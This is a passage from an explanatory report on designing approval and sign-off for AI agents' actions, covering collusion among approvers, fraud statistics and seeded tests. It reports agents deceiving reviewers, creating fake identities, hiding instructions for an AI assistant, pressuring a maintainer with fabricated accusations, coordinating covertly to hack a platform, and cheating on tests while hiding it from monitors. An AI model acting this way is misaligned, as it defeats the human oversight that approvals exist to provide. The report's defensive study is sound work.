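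$$A = 1 - \left[\,b\,c + (1-b)\,f\,\right]$$

Suppose 1% of requests are bad and approvers wrongly refuse 2% of the sound ones. Approvers who catch every bad request would approve 97.0% of all requests, compared with 98.0% for approvers who catch none. A company watching only the approval rate could not tell the two groups apart, and a target for refusals would encourage approvers to turn down sound requests.

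The catch rate helps distinguish approval by habit from approval of good requests, so Anthropic's planted command is more informative than its 97%. Companies can measure their own catch rate with seeded test requests, and can also have someone who doesn't know the original decision re-read a random sample of approved requests. de Figueiredo and colleagues re-read 231 approved warrants, though they knew judges had approved all of them. Most looked justified and several had a very thin basis, so the findings don't support the claim that judges approve anything or the claim that all the applications are good.

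Large differences between approvers can also be a sign that some approve by habit. Some Utah judges approved nearly every application, while others in the same district approved fewer than 80%. If all the judges carefully applied the same standard to similar applications, their approval rates should not differ this much. Officers told the researchers that they sometimes held an application until a more favourable judge came on duty. If they did this mainly with weak applications, the lenient judges saw weaker cases than their colleagues did, and the approval rates understate the difference in strictness.

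The approval system should record when each approver opened the request and which evidence they looked at. The company can then easily find the worst cases, where someone approved a request too quickly to have read it, such as a three-page database request approved in four seconds. Reading times are a less reliable sign of care in other cases, because a fast approval may be fine for a request that an approver has seen many times, and an approver who leaves a form open without reading it will appear thorough.

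## Preventing collusion among approvers

Collusion means that approvers agree, openly or tacitly, to let through what they should refuse. NIST recommends dual authorization to protect against insiders, and collusion defeats that protection. Clearer forms and shorter lists might lead an approver who clicks through requests out of habit to notice and refuse a fraudulent payment, but they do not stop colluding approvers, who already know what the request is.

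### Four kinds of collusion and their traces in the log

The most familiar kind of collusion is open conspiracy. At the online shop, a purchasing manager could tell the AI agent to pay a fake supplier and give two approvers a share of the money. Approvers can also trade favours without planning to steal anything. For example, two database administrators who hate waiting might stop questioning each other's requests, on the understanding that both will be approved. Deference means approving a request because the requester or an earlier approver is a superior. Capture happens more slowly, as an approver who works closely with one team comes to want what the team wants and judges its requests accordingly.

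People who collude rarely reward each other in cash, because cash leaves evidence. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) gives examples of subtler rewards. In French workplaces that the sociologist Michel Crozier studied, foremen shielded their workers from senior management and got a calmer workshop in return. American defence contractors gave jobs to civil servants they had dealt with, and could always say they had hired them for their talent.

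| Kind | Pattern in the approval log | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Open conspiracy | The same people approve a run of payments to one new supplier, often just below a limit | Only they know that supplier |
| Trading favours | Two people approve each other's requests faster and more often than their colleagues do | They understand each other's systems |
| Deference | Refusals almost vanish when the requester or first approver is senior | Senior staff send better requests |
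| Capture | One approver's refusals of one team's requests fade over months, while other approvers still refuse them | The approver has learned how the team's system works |

If an approver has never refused a particular requester, a company can check whether this is likely to be chance. Suppose the approver refuses 4% of all requests, and other approvers refuse 4% of that requester's requests. If the approver has handled 150 of the requester's requests and refused none, the probability of this happening by chance is 0.96¹⁵⁰, or about 0.2%. That justifies a closer look but not an accusation, because even if 100 such pairs of approver and requester were all innocent, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least one had the same record. With only 30 requests, a record of no refusals would occur by chance 29% of the time.

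Careful conspirators can also stage a few refusals. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish agreeing to misreport what a check found from agreeing not to check at all. An approver paid not to check leaves much the same log as one who approves out of habit, so the two can't be told apart from the log alone.

### What the fraud figures show

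The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly surveys its members about frauds that people commit against their employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

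Nearly half the frauds in the survey involved more than one person, so collusion is too common for a company to treat as a remote possibility. This share doesn't measure how often separation of duties fails, because the survey includes only frauds that happened and were discovered. If a two-person rule deters most lone thieves, it will raise the share of remaining frauds that involve several people.

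Many of the accomplices could not have been approvers, since 29% were vendors and 11% were customers. Other employees made up 48%. A kickback scheme between a purchasing clerk and a supplier counts as collusive fraud in these figures even if no second employee was involved. An honest second approver might still have stopped it.

The losses are also hard to interpret. ACFE suggests that having more people may let a group steal more, but larger thefts may instead need more people. Each investigator described the largest case they had handled in the period, which probably raises both the losses and the share of collusive cases. The survey compares losses with and without 18 controls, but separation of duties is not one of them. It reports that the main weakness was a lack of controls in 33% of cases and somebody overriding existing controls in 19%.

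### When collusion pays

*Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009) explains Tirole's 1986 model of collusion, which has an owner, a supervisor and a worker. The worker knows whether conditions are good or bad, but the owner does not. When conditions are good, the worker could slack and blame bad conditions, so the owner has to pay extra to get full effort. A supervisor who finds proof of good conditions can save the owner that extra pay. But a supervisor on a fixed salary gains nothing by handing over the proof, and the worker is willing to share the extra pay in exchange for silence. The owner's remedy is to reward the supervisor for disclosing the proof and to reduce what the worker can gain by hiding it.

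An approver on a fixed salary is in a similar position. If *G* is the gain that the colluders share, *q* the chance that the company catches them, *L* their combined loss if it does, and *C* the cost of arranging the deal and keeping everyone to it, collusion pays when

$$G > qL + C$$

The 1986 model sets *C* at zero because Tirole assumed that the supervisor and worker could make an enforceable deal for free. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) attributes the version in which making a deal has a cost to Tirole's work from 1992.

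Suppose the purchasing manager wants the agent to pay a fake invoice for $40,000. Everyone the company catches loses $50,000 in wages and fines, and recruiting each approver costs $2,500 in time and risk. The thieves keep the money even if caught, a realistic assumption since 56% of the victims in ACFE's survey recovered nothing. The table shows how large the invoice must be for the theft to be worth attempting.

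| Approvers who must collude | 10% chance of detection | 25% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,500 | $27,500 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $42,500 |
| 3 | $27,500 | $57,500 |
| 5 | $42,500 | $87,500 |

With two approvers and a 10% chance of detection, the colluders expect to lose $20,000 and gain $40,000, so the theft is profitable. The company can make it unprofitable by requiring five approvers or by raising the chance of detection to 25%. Better detection is usually cheaper than having three more people read every honest invoice. Neither change would make stealing a $1 million payment unprofitable, which is a good reason to limit how much any single approval can release.

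The formula fits theft better than favours. Companies rarely punish an approver for trusting a colleague, so *qL* is close to zero, and even a small gain, such as a quicker answer next time, is enough to motivate collusion. Long relationships also lower *C*, because people who expect to need each other again will keep an unspoken bargain.

Harsher penalties can backfire by raising the bribe a manager will offer. If an approver spots the fake invoice, the manager stands to lose $50,000 if the approver reports it, and so will pay more for silence than the invoice alone would justify. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, find this effect in a model of auditors and managers, where the larger bribe makes collusion more expensive to prevent.

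### Corruptible approvers under shared pressure

The k-of-n formula used earlier for missed mistakes also gives the chance that a requester can find enough corruptible approvers. In the middle column below, each approver is corruptible with probability 5%, independently of the others. In the last column, the average is still 5%, but one request in ten comes with pressure that affects every approver. Each is corruptible with probability 41% under that pressure and 1% otherwise.

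| Rule | Independent approvers | Shared pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 1.7% |
| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 6.9% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 3.3% |

Shared pressure makes the 3-of-5 rule about 29 times as likely to fail. The rule looks safer than 2-of-2 when approvers are independent, but it is worse under shared pressure. If all five administrators fear for their jobs, the requester needs approval from only the three who are most afraid.

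Such pressure might come from a manager who decides everyone's bonus, or from a sales target the whole company is about to miss. ACFE reports that 16% of perpetrators who falsified financial statements faced excessive pressure from inside their organisation, compared with 5% of all perpetrators. To estimate its risk, a company therefore has to ask who could put pressure on enough approvers at once, rather than how honest each one is.

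The independent figures are also too pessimistic because they are calculated as if the requester knows which approvers would accept a bribe. In practice, the requester has to guess, and an approver who refuses the bribe may report it.

### Defences and what they cost in expertise

ACFE compares organisations that had various controls when the fraud occurred with those that did not:

| Control | Median loss with it | Median loss without it | Months to detection, with and without |
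|---|---|---|---|
| Job rotation or mandatory leave | $65,000 | $128,000 | 8 and 12 |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 | $149,000 | 8 and 16 |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | $100,000 | $108,000 | 8 and 12 |
| Code of conduct | $100,000 | $200,000 | 12 and 18 |

These are correlations, and they probably overstate what all of the controls achieve. Writing a code of conduct, the control in the last row, is unlikely to halve theft by itself. More likely, well-run organisations tend to have codes and audits and also suffer smaller frauds.

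Rotation breaks up the long relationships that sustain favours. Tirole recommends moving supervisors fairly often, and points to French civil servants who move between organisations. In a 2004 laboratory experiment by the economist Klaus Abbink, some players could bribe others who acted as officials. Players who met a new partner each round bribed less than those who kept the same one. But new approvers know the system least. Beginners did much worse than advanced programmers in the coding experiment described earlier, so careless rotation could let through far more honest mistakes than the number of frauds it prevents. Replacing one approver at a time, every six months or so, keeps somebody experienced on each request.

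Random assignment stops requesters from choosing whom to ask, as some police officers in Utah did when they waited for a more lenient judge. If the harness picks two of the five administrators at random, and both must agree, the chance that both are corruptible falls from 2.3% to 0.25% in the independent case. The best field evidence comes from Gujarat in India, where factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made all these changes at once, the experiment does not isolate the effect of random assignment.

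A random draw can pick two people who don't understand the request. If two of the five approvers are database experts, a random pair contains neither expert 30% of the time. Drawing one expert and one of the other three avoids this and still leaves six possible pairs. The harness must also keep the same pair when somebody withdraws a request and resubmits it. Otherwise, a requester can keep resubmitting until the draw picks the pair they want.

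Approvers from different units are less likely to share a boss or targets, or to owe each other favours. There is little direct evidence that choosing them this way reduces collusion, although Crozier's foremen show how easily people side with those they work beside. An approver from another unit will know less about the action and can still be won over in time, so this approach works best with slow rotation.

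Rewards for refusal follow most directly from Tirole's model, but they are the hardest to use well. The model assumes that a supervisor can hide evidence but cannot invent it. A real approver can earn the reward by refusing a sound request, or by having a friend submit a bad one and splitting the money. Suppose 1% of requests are bad, and an approver catches 66% of them and wrongly refuses 5% of the sound ones. If each refusal earned the same bonus, about 88% of the bonus money would go to refusals of sound requests. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, add that the company also has to pay honest approvers, who would have refused anyway, because it cannot tell them from dishonest ones. It is safer to pay approvers only for reporting an attempted bribe or threat that an investigation then confirms.

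Outside audits have the strongest evidence. In an Indonesian experiment published in 2007, Benjamin Olken told some villages that government auditors would certainly check their road projects, up from the usual chance of about 4%. Missing spending fell by eight percentage points. Kofman and Lawarree treat internal auditors as free but open to collusion and external auditors as costly but honest, which suggests using outsiders for a sample of requests. Auditors who review requests later have time to learn about each case, so the approvers lose no expertise. Audits work mainly by making approvers expect a check, so the company should choose the sample at random and include requests that looked ordinary.

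These measures may not be worthwhile for minor actions. The thesis *Internal controls, collusion, and hierarchical structure* finds that when employees can collude easily, an internal control can reduce the combined welfare of employer and employees even though it raises output.

### AI systems that approve other AI systems

Several studies have found that language models favour writing by language models. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models rated their own text above text by others that human judges considered equally good, and that the models best at recognising their own text favoured it most. Laurito and colleagues (2025) found that models choosing between descriptions of products, research papers and films preferred AI-written ones more often than people did. Both teams tested models that are now old, and neither studied approvals. But these results, together with Kim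 and colleagues' finding that models overrate weaker models from the same company, justify keeping the agent's prose away from an AI reviewer. Removing the author's name may not be enough if the reviewer can recognise the style.

Active coordination is a more serious problem. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It examines how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days while coordinating on an unsanctioned message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 joined the attack. Redwood Research (2026), whose researcher worked on the investigation, reports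 that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. It also reports OpenAI's account that agents had used such boards in training since May, about two months earlier.

The incident shows that a company cannot count two agents as separate parties just because it started them in separate sessions. The six cyber agencies' advice to use agreement among several agents for actions of moderate stakes depends on the agents being separate parties. The incident doesn't show how often AI reviewers would collude, because none of these agents was approving another's requests.

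Tirole's formula is also less useful for AI reviewers. A model has no salary or career to lose, so the company has to make coordination difficult and give the reviewer nothing to gain from it. A reviewer should have no tools, no memory between requests and no storage that another agent can write to. It should send agents only "approve", "refuse" or "cannot tell", because it could use a written explanation to pass them a message. People can still read the explanation in a log that agents cannot open. The company should also not train or score the reviewer on whether the agent finishes its task, since that would give both the same goal.

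Rotating AI reviewers is easy because each new copy of a model has the same knowledge as the last, but it achieves little because the new copy also has the same weaknesses.

noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so the harness should write the approval log itself instead of collecting the agents' own accounts. A company should count all its agents' approvals as one until it has tried and failed to pass a message between them. For consequential actions, at least one further approval should come from a person whom neither the agents nor the requester can choose.

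## Handling requests written to win approval

Honest, attentive and independent approvers can still agree to a bad action because the request is persuasive. Some agents write misleading requests to get past approvers. Probably more often, an agent misleads them unintentionally, because of its training or because its summary omits something.

### Misleading without a plan to deceive

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Raters can reward only what looks right to them, so a model can raise its score by being either correct or convincing. Wen and colleagues measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After the models were trained on human feedback, evaluators working under time limits accepted a larger share of the models' wrong answers. The increase was about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming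 tasks.

The researchers also tried rewarding a model only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Accuracy improved, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, evaluators often chose "unsure" because the explanations were unconvincing. An agent that is right may therefore write a less convincing request than one that is wrong, and approvers who judge requests by how well they read will sometimes refuse the correct one.

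Those models are now old, and newer research has focused on the effects of penalising misbehaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a monitor that read agents' written reasoning helped determine their training reward. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but stopped revealing it in their reasoning. A 2026 study that Vaid cites found that penalising only the final actions could also produce concealment, which carried over to new tasks. A company that trains its own agent on approvers' decisions would risk the same result, because it would be rewarding the agent for getting approval. Changing the agent's instructions or permissions is a safer response to refusals.

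A request can also mislead by omission. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example from tests by the AI security firm Gray Swan. An agent that was supposed to free up space in a file store shared by several teams deleted a 9.1 GB file that another team was still using, and did not report this. A summary that said "freed 9.1 GB" would have been true but would have left out that the file was in use.

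Approvers cannot rely on an agent to tell them whether it broke any rules. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked models this after hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model had tried to cheat at least some of the time. The models did not consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but in other cases a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Approvers should check the harness's log of what the agent did and give little weight to the agent's own assurance.

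### How widely models differ

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. The firm ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each version five times. The table combines rates from the tracker with others that Faisal reports.

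| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise (the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

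Choosing a model that cheats less can prevent more bad requests from passing than adding an approver. In these tests, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated a tenth as often as Gemini 4 Neon. A second approver with the nurses' miss rate would cut the number of bad requests that pass to about a third, but only if the two approvers' misses were independent. The comparison is rough because cheating in a test isn't the same as sending a bad request.

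A low score in one setting also may not carry over to another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) covers an earlier version of the model at the top of the table. In simulated hacking tests with its cyber safeguards off, that version carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than two older OpenAI models did, and some of its attacks involved fake identities.

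Telling models not to cheat helps, but not enough to replace review. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models increasingly strict orders not to cheat on hacking puzzles, and the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to, and cheating shifted from looking up answers online to probing the test's infrastructure.

### The AI Security Institute incident

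In late July 2026, AISI ran 122 tests in which agents from seven models tried to solve a simulated hacking challenge. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source program. Gooding explains in *UK Cyber Test* that coincidental matches had led the agent to the project, and that it wrongly expected the code to help it enter the simulated network. The agent hid the code behind a genuine-looking bug fix and submitted it to the program's maintainer, who approves or rejects changes.

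Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, spotted the malicious code and posted a public warning. Reuters (2026) reports that the agent insisted the change was harmless, then created a second account in the name of a German engineer and used it to agree with its own claim. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that the agent changed the code and said the malicious part was an accidental leftover from private testing. The agent also contacted the maintainer outside the public discussion.

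Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Anthropic's Claude to help assess it, and stood by his warning. The maintainer then refused the change.

AISI credits human review with stopping the attack, but says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The maintainer also had help from Demir, a passer-by looking for projects to put on his résumé, and most approvers cannot count on such help. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that security specialists responded by warning against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement.

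The test conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and it had no system for monitoring them in real time. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, a faulty prompt also ruled out the intended way into the network. AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents overstepped in some runs where they could have solved the task as intended.

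It is unclear whether the agent knew it was deceiving real people. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably real but seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* disagreed about what the incident meant. One said, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers kept choosing useful routes that nobody had authorised. Both views fit the facts. For an approver, the agent's beliefs matter less than its false statements, which are just as misleading if the agent thinks it is in a test.

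An agent has also put pressure on a reviewer outside tests. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent. The agent responded with a blog post accusing him of prejudice (Willison, 2026). Notebookcheck reports that the post included fabricated allegations. An approver who expects this kind of attack has a reason to approve the next request.

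### The pressure on the maintainer of xz

People had used fake supporters more successfully before. xz is a compression program included in many Linux systems. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent useful improvements to its only active maintainer, Lasse Collin. In 2022, other accounts complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Many researchers believe these accounts belonged to the same operation. Collin explained that xz was an unpaid hobby and that he had mental health problems. He gradually gave Jia Tan the power to approve and publish changes.

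In early 2024, Jia Tan released versions of XZ Utils containing a back door. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March while investigating why logins were taking about half a second too long. As with Citi's $81 trillion error, someone caught the problem by noticing its effects rather than by reviewing the request.

The accounts pressed Collin to appoint another approver, while Mythos 5 sought approval for one change. Pressure to appoint someone is more dangerous, because a new approver can let through any number of later requests. A company should be especially wary of adding an approver in response to complaints about delays.

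The xz operation also took far longer, at more than two years compared with 34.5 hours for the Mythos 5 run. Agents can build up a record of good work quickly too. TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (2026) describes an agent that proposed 103 changes to 95 software projects within two weeks of opening its account, then cited the accepted ones as proof of competence when it emailed maintainers to ask for paid work. A long list of approved requests used to show that somebody had invested time in a project, but it is now weak evidence of good intentions.

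### Asking again until somebody agrees

An agent that gets a refusal can simply ask again. If review catches a share *c* of bad requests, and an agent submits the same bad request up to *r* times to fresh approvers who judge it independently, the chance that it passes at least once is

$$P = 1 - c^{\,r}$$

| Catch rate for one submission | One try | Five tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77.7% (pairs of nurses in the simulation trial) | 22% | 72% | 92% |
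| 90% | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If review catches 90% of bad requests at each attempt and the agent may try five times, a bad request gets through 41% of the time. To lower that to 10%, review would have to catch about 98% at each attempt.

The formula overstates the danger when approvers tend to notice the same things. Suppose one bad request in ten fools every approver and the other nine fool none. Then 10% of bad requests would pass, however often the agent resubmitted them unchanged. Shared blind spots therefore make resubmitting less useful to the agent, although they also reduce the benefit of a second approver.

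An agent can rewrite a refused request, and it may learn from each refusal what to change. If reviewers caught 90% of bad requests on the first try and ten percentage points fewer on each later try, about 85% would pass within five tries. This can happen without any intent to deceive. If an administrator refuses a database rebuild because "the request doesn't mention a backup", the agent may add a sentence saying that a backup exists.

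The harness needs to record refusals. It should compare new requests with refused ones by their effect, such as deleting or overwriting the database "orders", because comparing digests won't catch a reworded request. It should also catch attempts to split a refused action into smaller ones. When a request matches, the harness should send it to the same approvers, with the earlier refusal attached and the changes marked. After a second refusal, it should pause the task until a person has found out why the agent keeps asking.

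Approvers who see that a request was refused before may refuse it again even when the agent has fixed the problem. Honest revision is useful, and a company shouldn't punish it. Approvers should review the request afresh when there is new evidence from another system, such as a successful test restore, but not when only the wording has changed.

### Who should see the refusals

Vaid's experiments suggest keeping refused requests away from other agents. Agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules, and they could read a record of their teammates' work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. However, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record then cheated themselves, even though the record nearly always labelled the cheat as rejected.

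Seeing the rejected cheat may not explain all 59 cases. In another experiment, a third of agents cheated before the record contained any examples, after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. But a refused request can clearly show other agents how to cheat. Approvers should see the full history, while other agents should see at most a statement of the rule.

A warning from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. But when the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning. One mistaken approval can therefore lead to many more bad requests, so the company should remove the approval from the agents' shared record as soon as somebody discovers the mistake. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the approval reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

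These results come mainly from one OpenAI model working on one kind of task. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

### Keeping persuasion inside the request

Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers before it contacted them. An agent can't research approvers it can't identify, so the harness should choose the approvers, withhold their names, including after a refusal, and block the agent from emailing or messaging them. Approvers who need to ask the agent something can do so through the approval system, which shows the question and answer to every approver.

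Comments from other people are harder to handle. If the approval page had hidden comments from unknown accounts, the maintainer would not have seen anything from the invented German engineer, but he would have missed Demir's warning too. Support should count only if it comes from a registered approver, but an objection from anyone should pause the request until an approver has checked it. Somebody could abuse this to cause delays, but a delay usually does less harm than a bad approval.

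AI reviewers also need protection from the text. In the same run, the agent hid instructions in a message where a developer's AI coding assistant might read and follow them. An AI reviewer should get the exact action, along with facts from other systems, as on the database request form. It should not get any free text that the agent could have written or chosen.

Independent facts also help people resist persuasion. Demir settled the argument by running the code. Reading more replies couldn't have settled it, because the agent could always write another.

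### A reviewer who argues against the request

A request normally contains only the case for approval. A company can correct this by assigning one reviewer, the critic, to make the best case against. Some evidence suggests that opposing arguments help. In Palod and colleagues' small experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they also saw an argument against the answer. In a 2024 study, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw no arguments. The debaters could support their claims with quotations that the system had checked against the story, so the result may not apply to a critic who has only the agent's own account.

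An assigned critic may also be less useful than a person who really disagrees. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups thought better when a member genuinely dissented than when one was assigned to play devil's advocate. Approvers know that the critic has to object, so they learn nothing from the fact that it did. If the critic raises the same objection every week, they will stop reading it.

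For that reason, the critic should have to find a fact that approvers can verify, such as "the backup has failed for three nights", or report that they searched and found none. The critic's argument should not count as a vote, because a critic who always votes "no" would block every action when approval must be unanimous. Rotating the role would keep any one person from being seen as a constant complainer.

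An AI model could do this work more cheaply than a person. Claude helped Demir recognise malicious code that another Anthropic model had written, but one case can't show how reliable such a critic would be. As with any AI reviewer, the company should prefer a model that makes different mistakes from the agent's, and have the harness supply the backup logs and other records. Nobody appears to have tested an assigned critic on agents' approval requests, so a company that uses one should compare how often bad requests are caught with and without it.

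### Whether more approvers help against the same text

Adding approvers helps less when a request's description misleads them all in the same way, as a persuasive one can. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who read only a short description approved 55% of bad requests. If approvers with that error rate judged independently and all had to agree, two would let through 30% of bad requests and five would let through 5%. Suppose instead that 40% of bad requests convince everyone, and that each approver independently falls for a quarter of the rest. One approver would still let through 55%, but two would let through 44% and five would let through 40%.

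Individual volunteers who saw the most informative page in the same experiment approved only 24%. In this example, giving one person better information does more than adding four people who read the description.

A company that already has two approvers can give them different material. One reads the whole request, including the agent's reasons. The other decides before reading anything the agent wrote, using only the action, the original instructions and facts from other systems. The second approver will sometimes not know the reason for a sound request and should then answer "I cannot tell" instead of guessing.

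## Testing whether sign-off works

An approval log records who agreed to each action and when, but not whether they should have. If two administrators approve 500 requests in a row, the log looks the same whether all 500 were sound or five were mistakes that nobody has noticed yet. People notice a deleted database within minutes, but an agent with unnecessary permissions may cause no trouble for a year. The company can't use the log to calculate what share of bad requests its approvers catch, because it doesn't know how many they missed. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) points out that agent frameworks don't supply this information either, so a company can't tell whether its approval policy is too strict or too lax.

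Records of whether approvers followed the procedure aren't enough to tell whether sign-off works. The Sydney nurses, for instance, nearly always double-checked but almost never did so independently. People can also catch errors without following the procedure. In the simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff caught or avoided a median of six of the eight planted hazards but carried out a median of only one of the seven double-check steps.

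A company can measure the catch rate with seeded test requests, which are harmless requests made to look bad and placed among real ones. The catch rate is the share of these that the approvers refuse. The planted command in the Claude Code study was one such test.

### A testing procedure

Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how a crime laboratory in Houston hides made-up cases among its real ones. A similar procedure for agents' requests has seven steps:

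1. Someone who does not approve requests writes the seeds. In Houston, a separate quality unit does this and reports directly to management.
2. The author bases the seeds on past incidents, near misses and refused requests, in roughly the proportions in which the company expects each fault.
3. The author records in advance what counts as a catch. "Refuse" counts, and "I cannot tell" counts separately, because it holds the action without identifying the fault.
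4. Software chooses at random when each seed appears, including at night and late in a long session.
5. Each approver answers without seeing the other's answer, and the harness collects both answers even if the first is a refusal.
6. The harness makes sure that no seed can run, whatever the approvers answer.
7. Once both have answered, the approval page reveals the test and shows the fault.

The third step prevents arguments later. The Houston laboratory counted all 901 completed test cases as satisfactory, even though in one a supervisor and then an analyst had overlooked a box ticked to request fingerprint work.

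Step 5 requires a record of the decision itself, because people may notice a fault and still approve. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, one of five radiation therapists named every planted error aloud, then got distracted and approved all the scans.

Step 6 needs the most care because the approval page has to show a dangerous action, such as deleting the production database, while the stored action does nothing. Bybit's attackers used the reverse mismatch, showing a harmless action on the page while the stored action was harmful. The test system should therefore be able to create pages only for actions that carry a test mark, and the real executor should refuse any action with that mark. Approved seeds can go to a second executor that has no permissions and only records the result. Before the first test, staff should approve several seeds on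 purpose and confirm that nothing runs.

The catch rate depends largely on how obvious the planted errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had changed some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41% at three points and 55% at four. A company could therefore raise its catch rate just by planting more obvious errors.

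Catch rates also mean little without the rate of false blocks. In *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), five hospital physicists reviewed 20 automatically generated radiotherapy plans. Four plans had a deliberately wrong margin, the border around the target that allows for movement and other uncertainty. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed all four errors. The other three caught all four but also flagged many correct margins as wrong, accepting only 13%, 31% and 63% of them. A company should therefore also plant requests that look unusual but are sound.

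### How airports use planted threats

Many airports use threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scan of a passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat, and the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, they examine the bag again without the added image, in case it also contains a real threat. The projections also make threats appear more often, which may make screeners less likely to miss them.

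Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projections of threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these items, and those with higher projection scores were more likely to find them. But screeners caught a larger share of projections than of smuggled items, so someone who catches 90% of projections will probably catch less than 90% of real threats.

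The projected images are not always realistic. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. The screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of images projected onto loose items in a tray, but 8% of those projected onto bags. Screeners might learn to look for flaws instead of weapons.

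Buser and colleagues also found that average scores rose over the four years, but they could not tell from the data whether screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. They found that as most scores approached the maximum, the scores became less useful for telling good screeners from average ones. The system did not measure false alarms on individual bags.

Airports run so many tests that they can detect patterns a small company would miss. *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, cites a study of projection data in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more threats after ten minutes. Their detection rate first fell by 2%, then declined faster as the shift went on.

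### Objections to seeded tests

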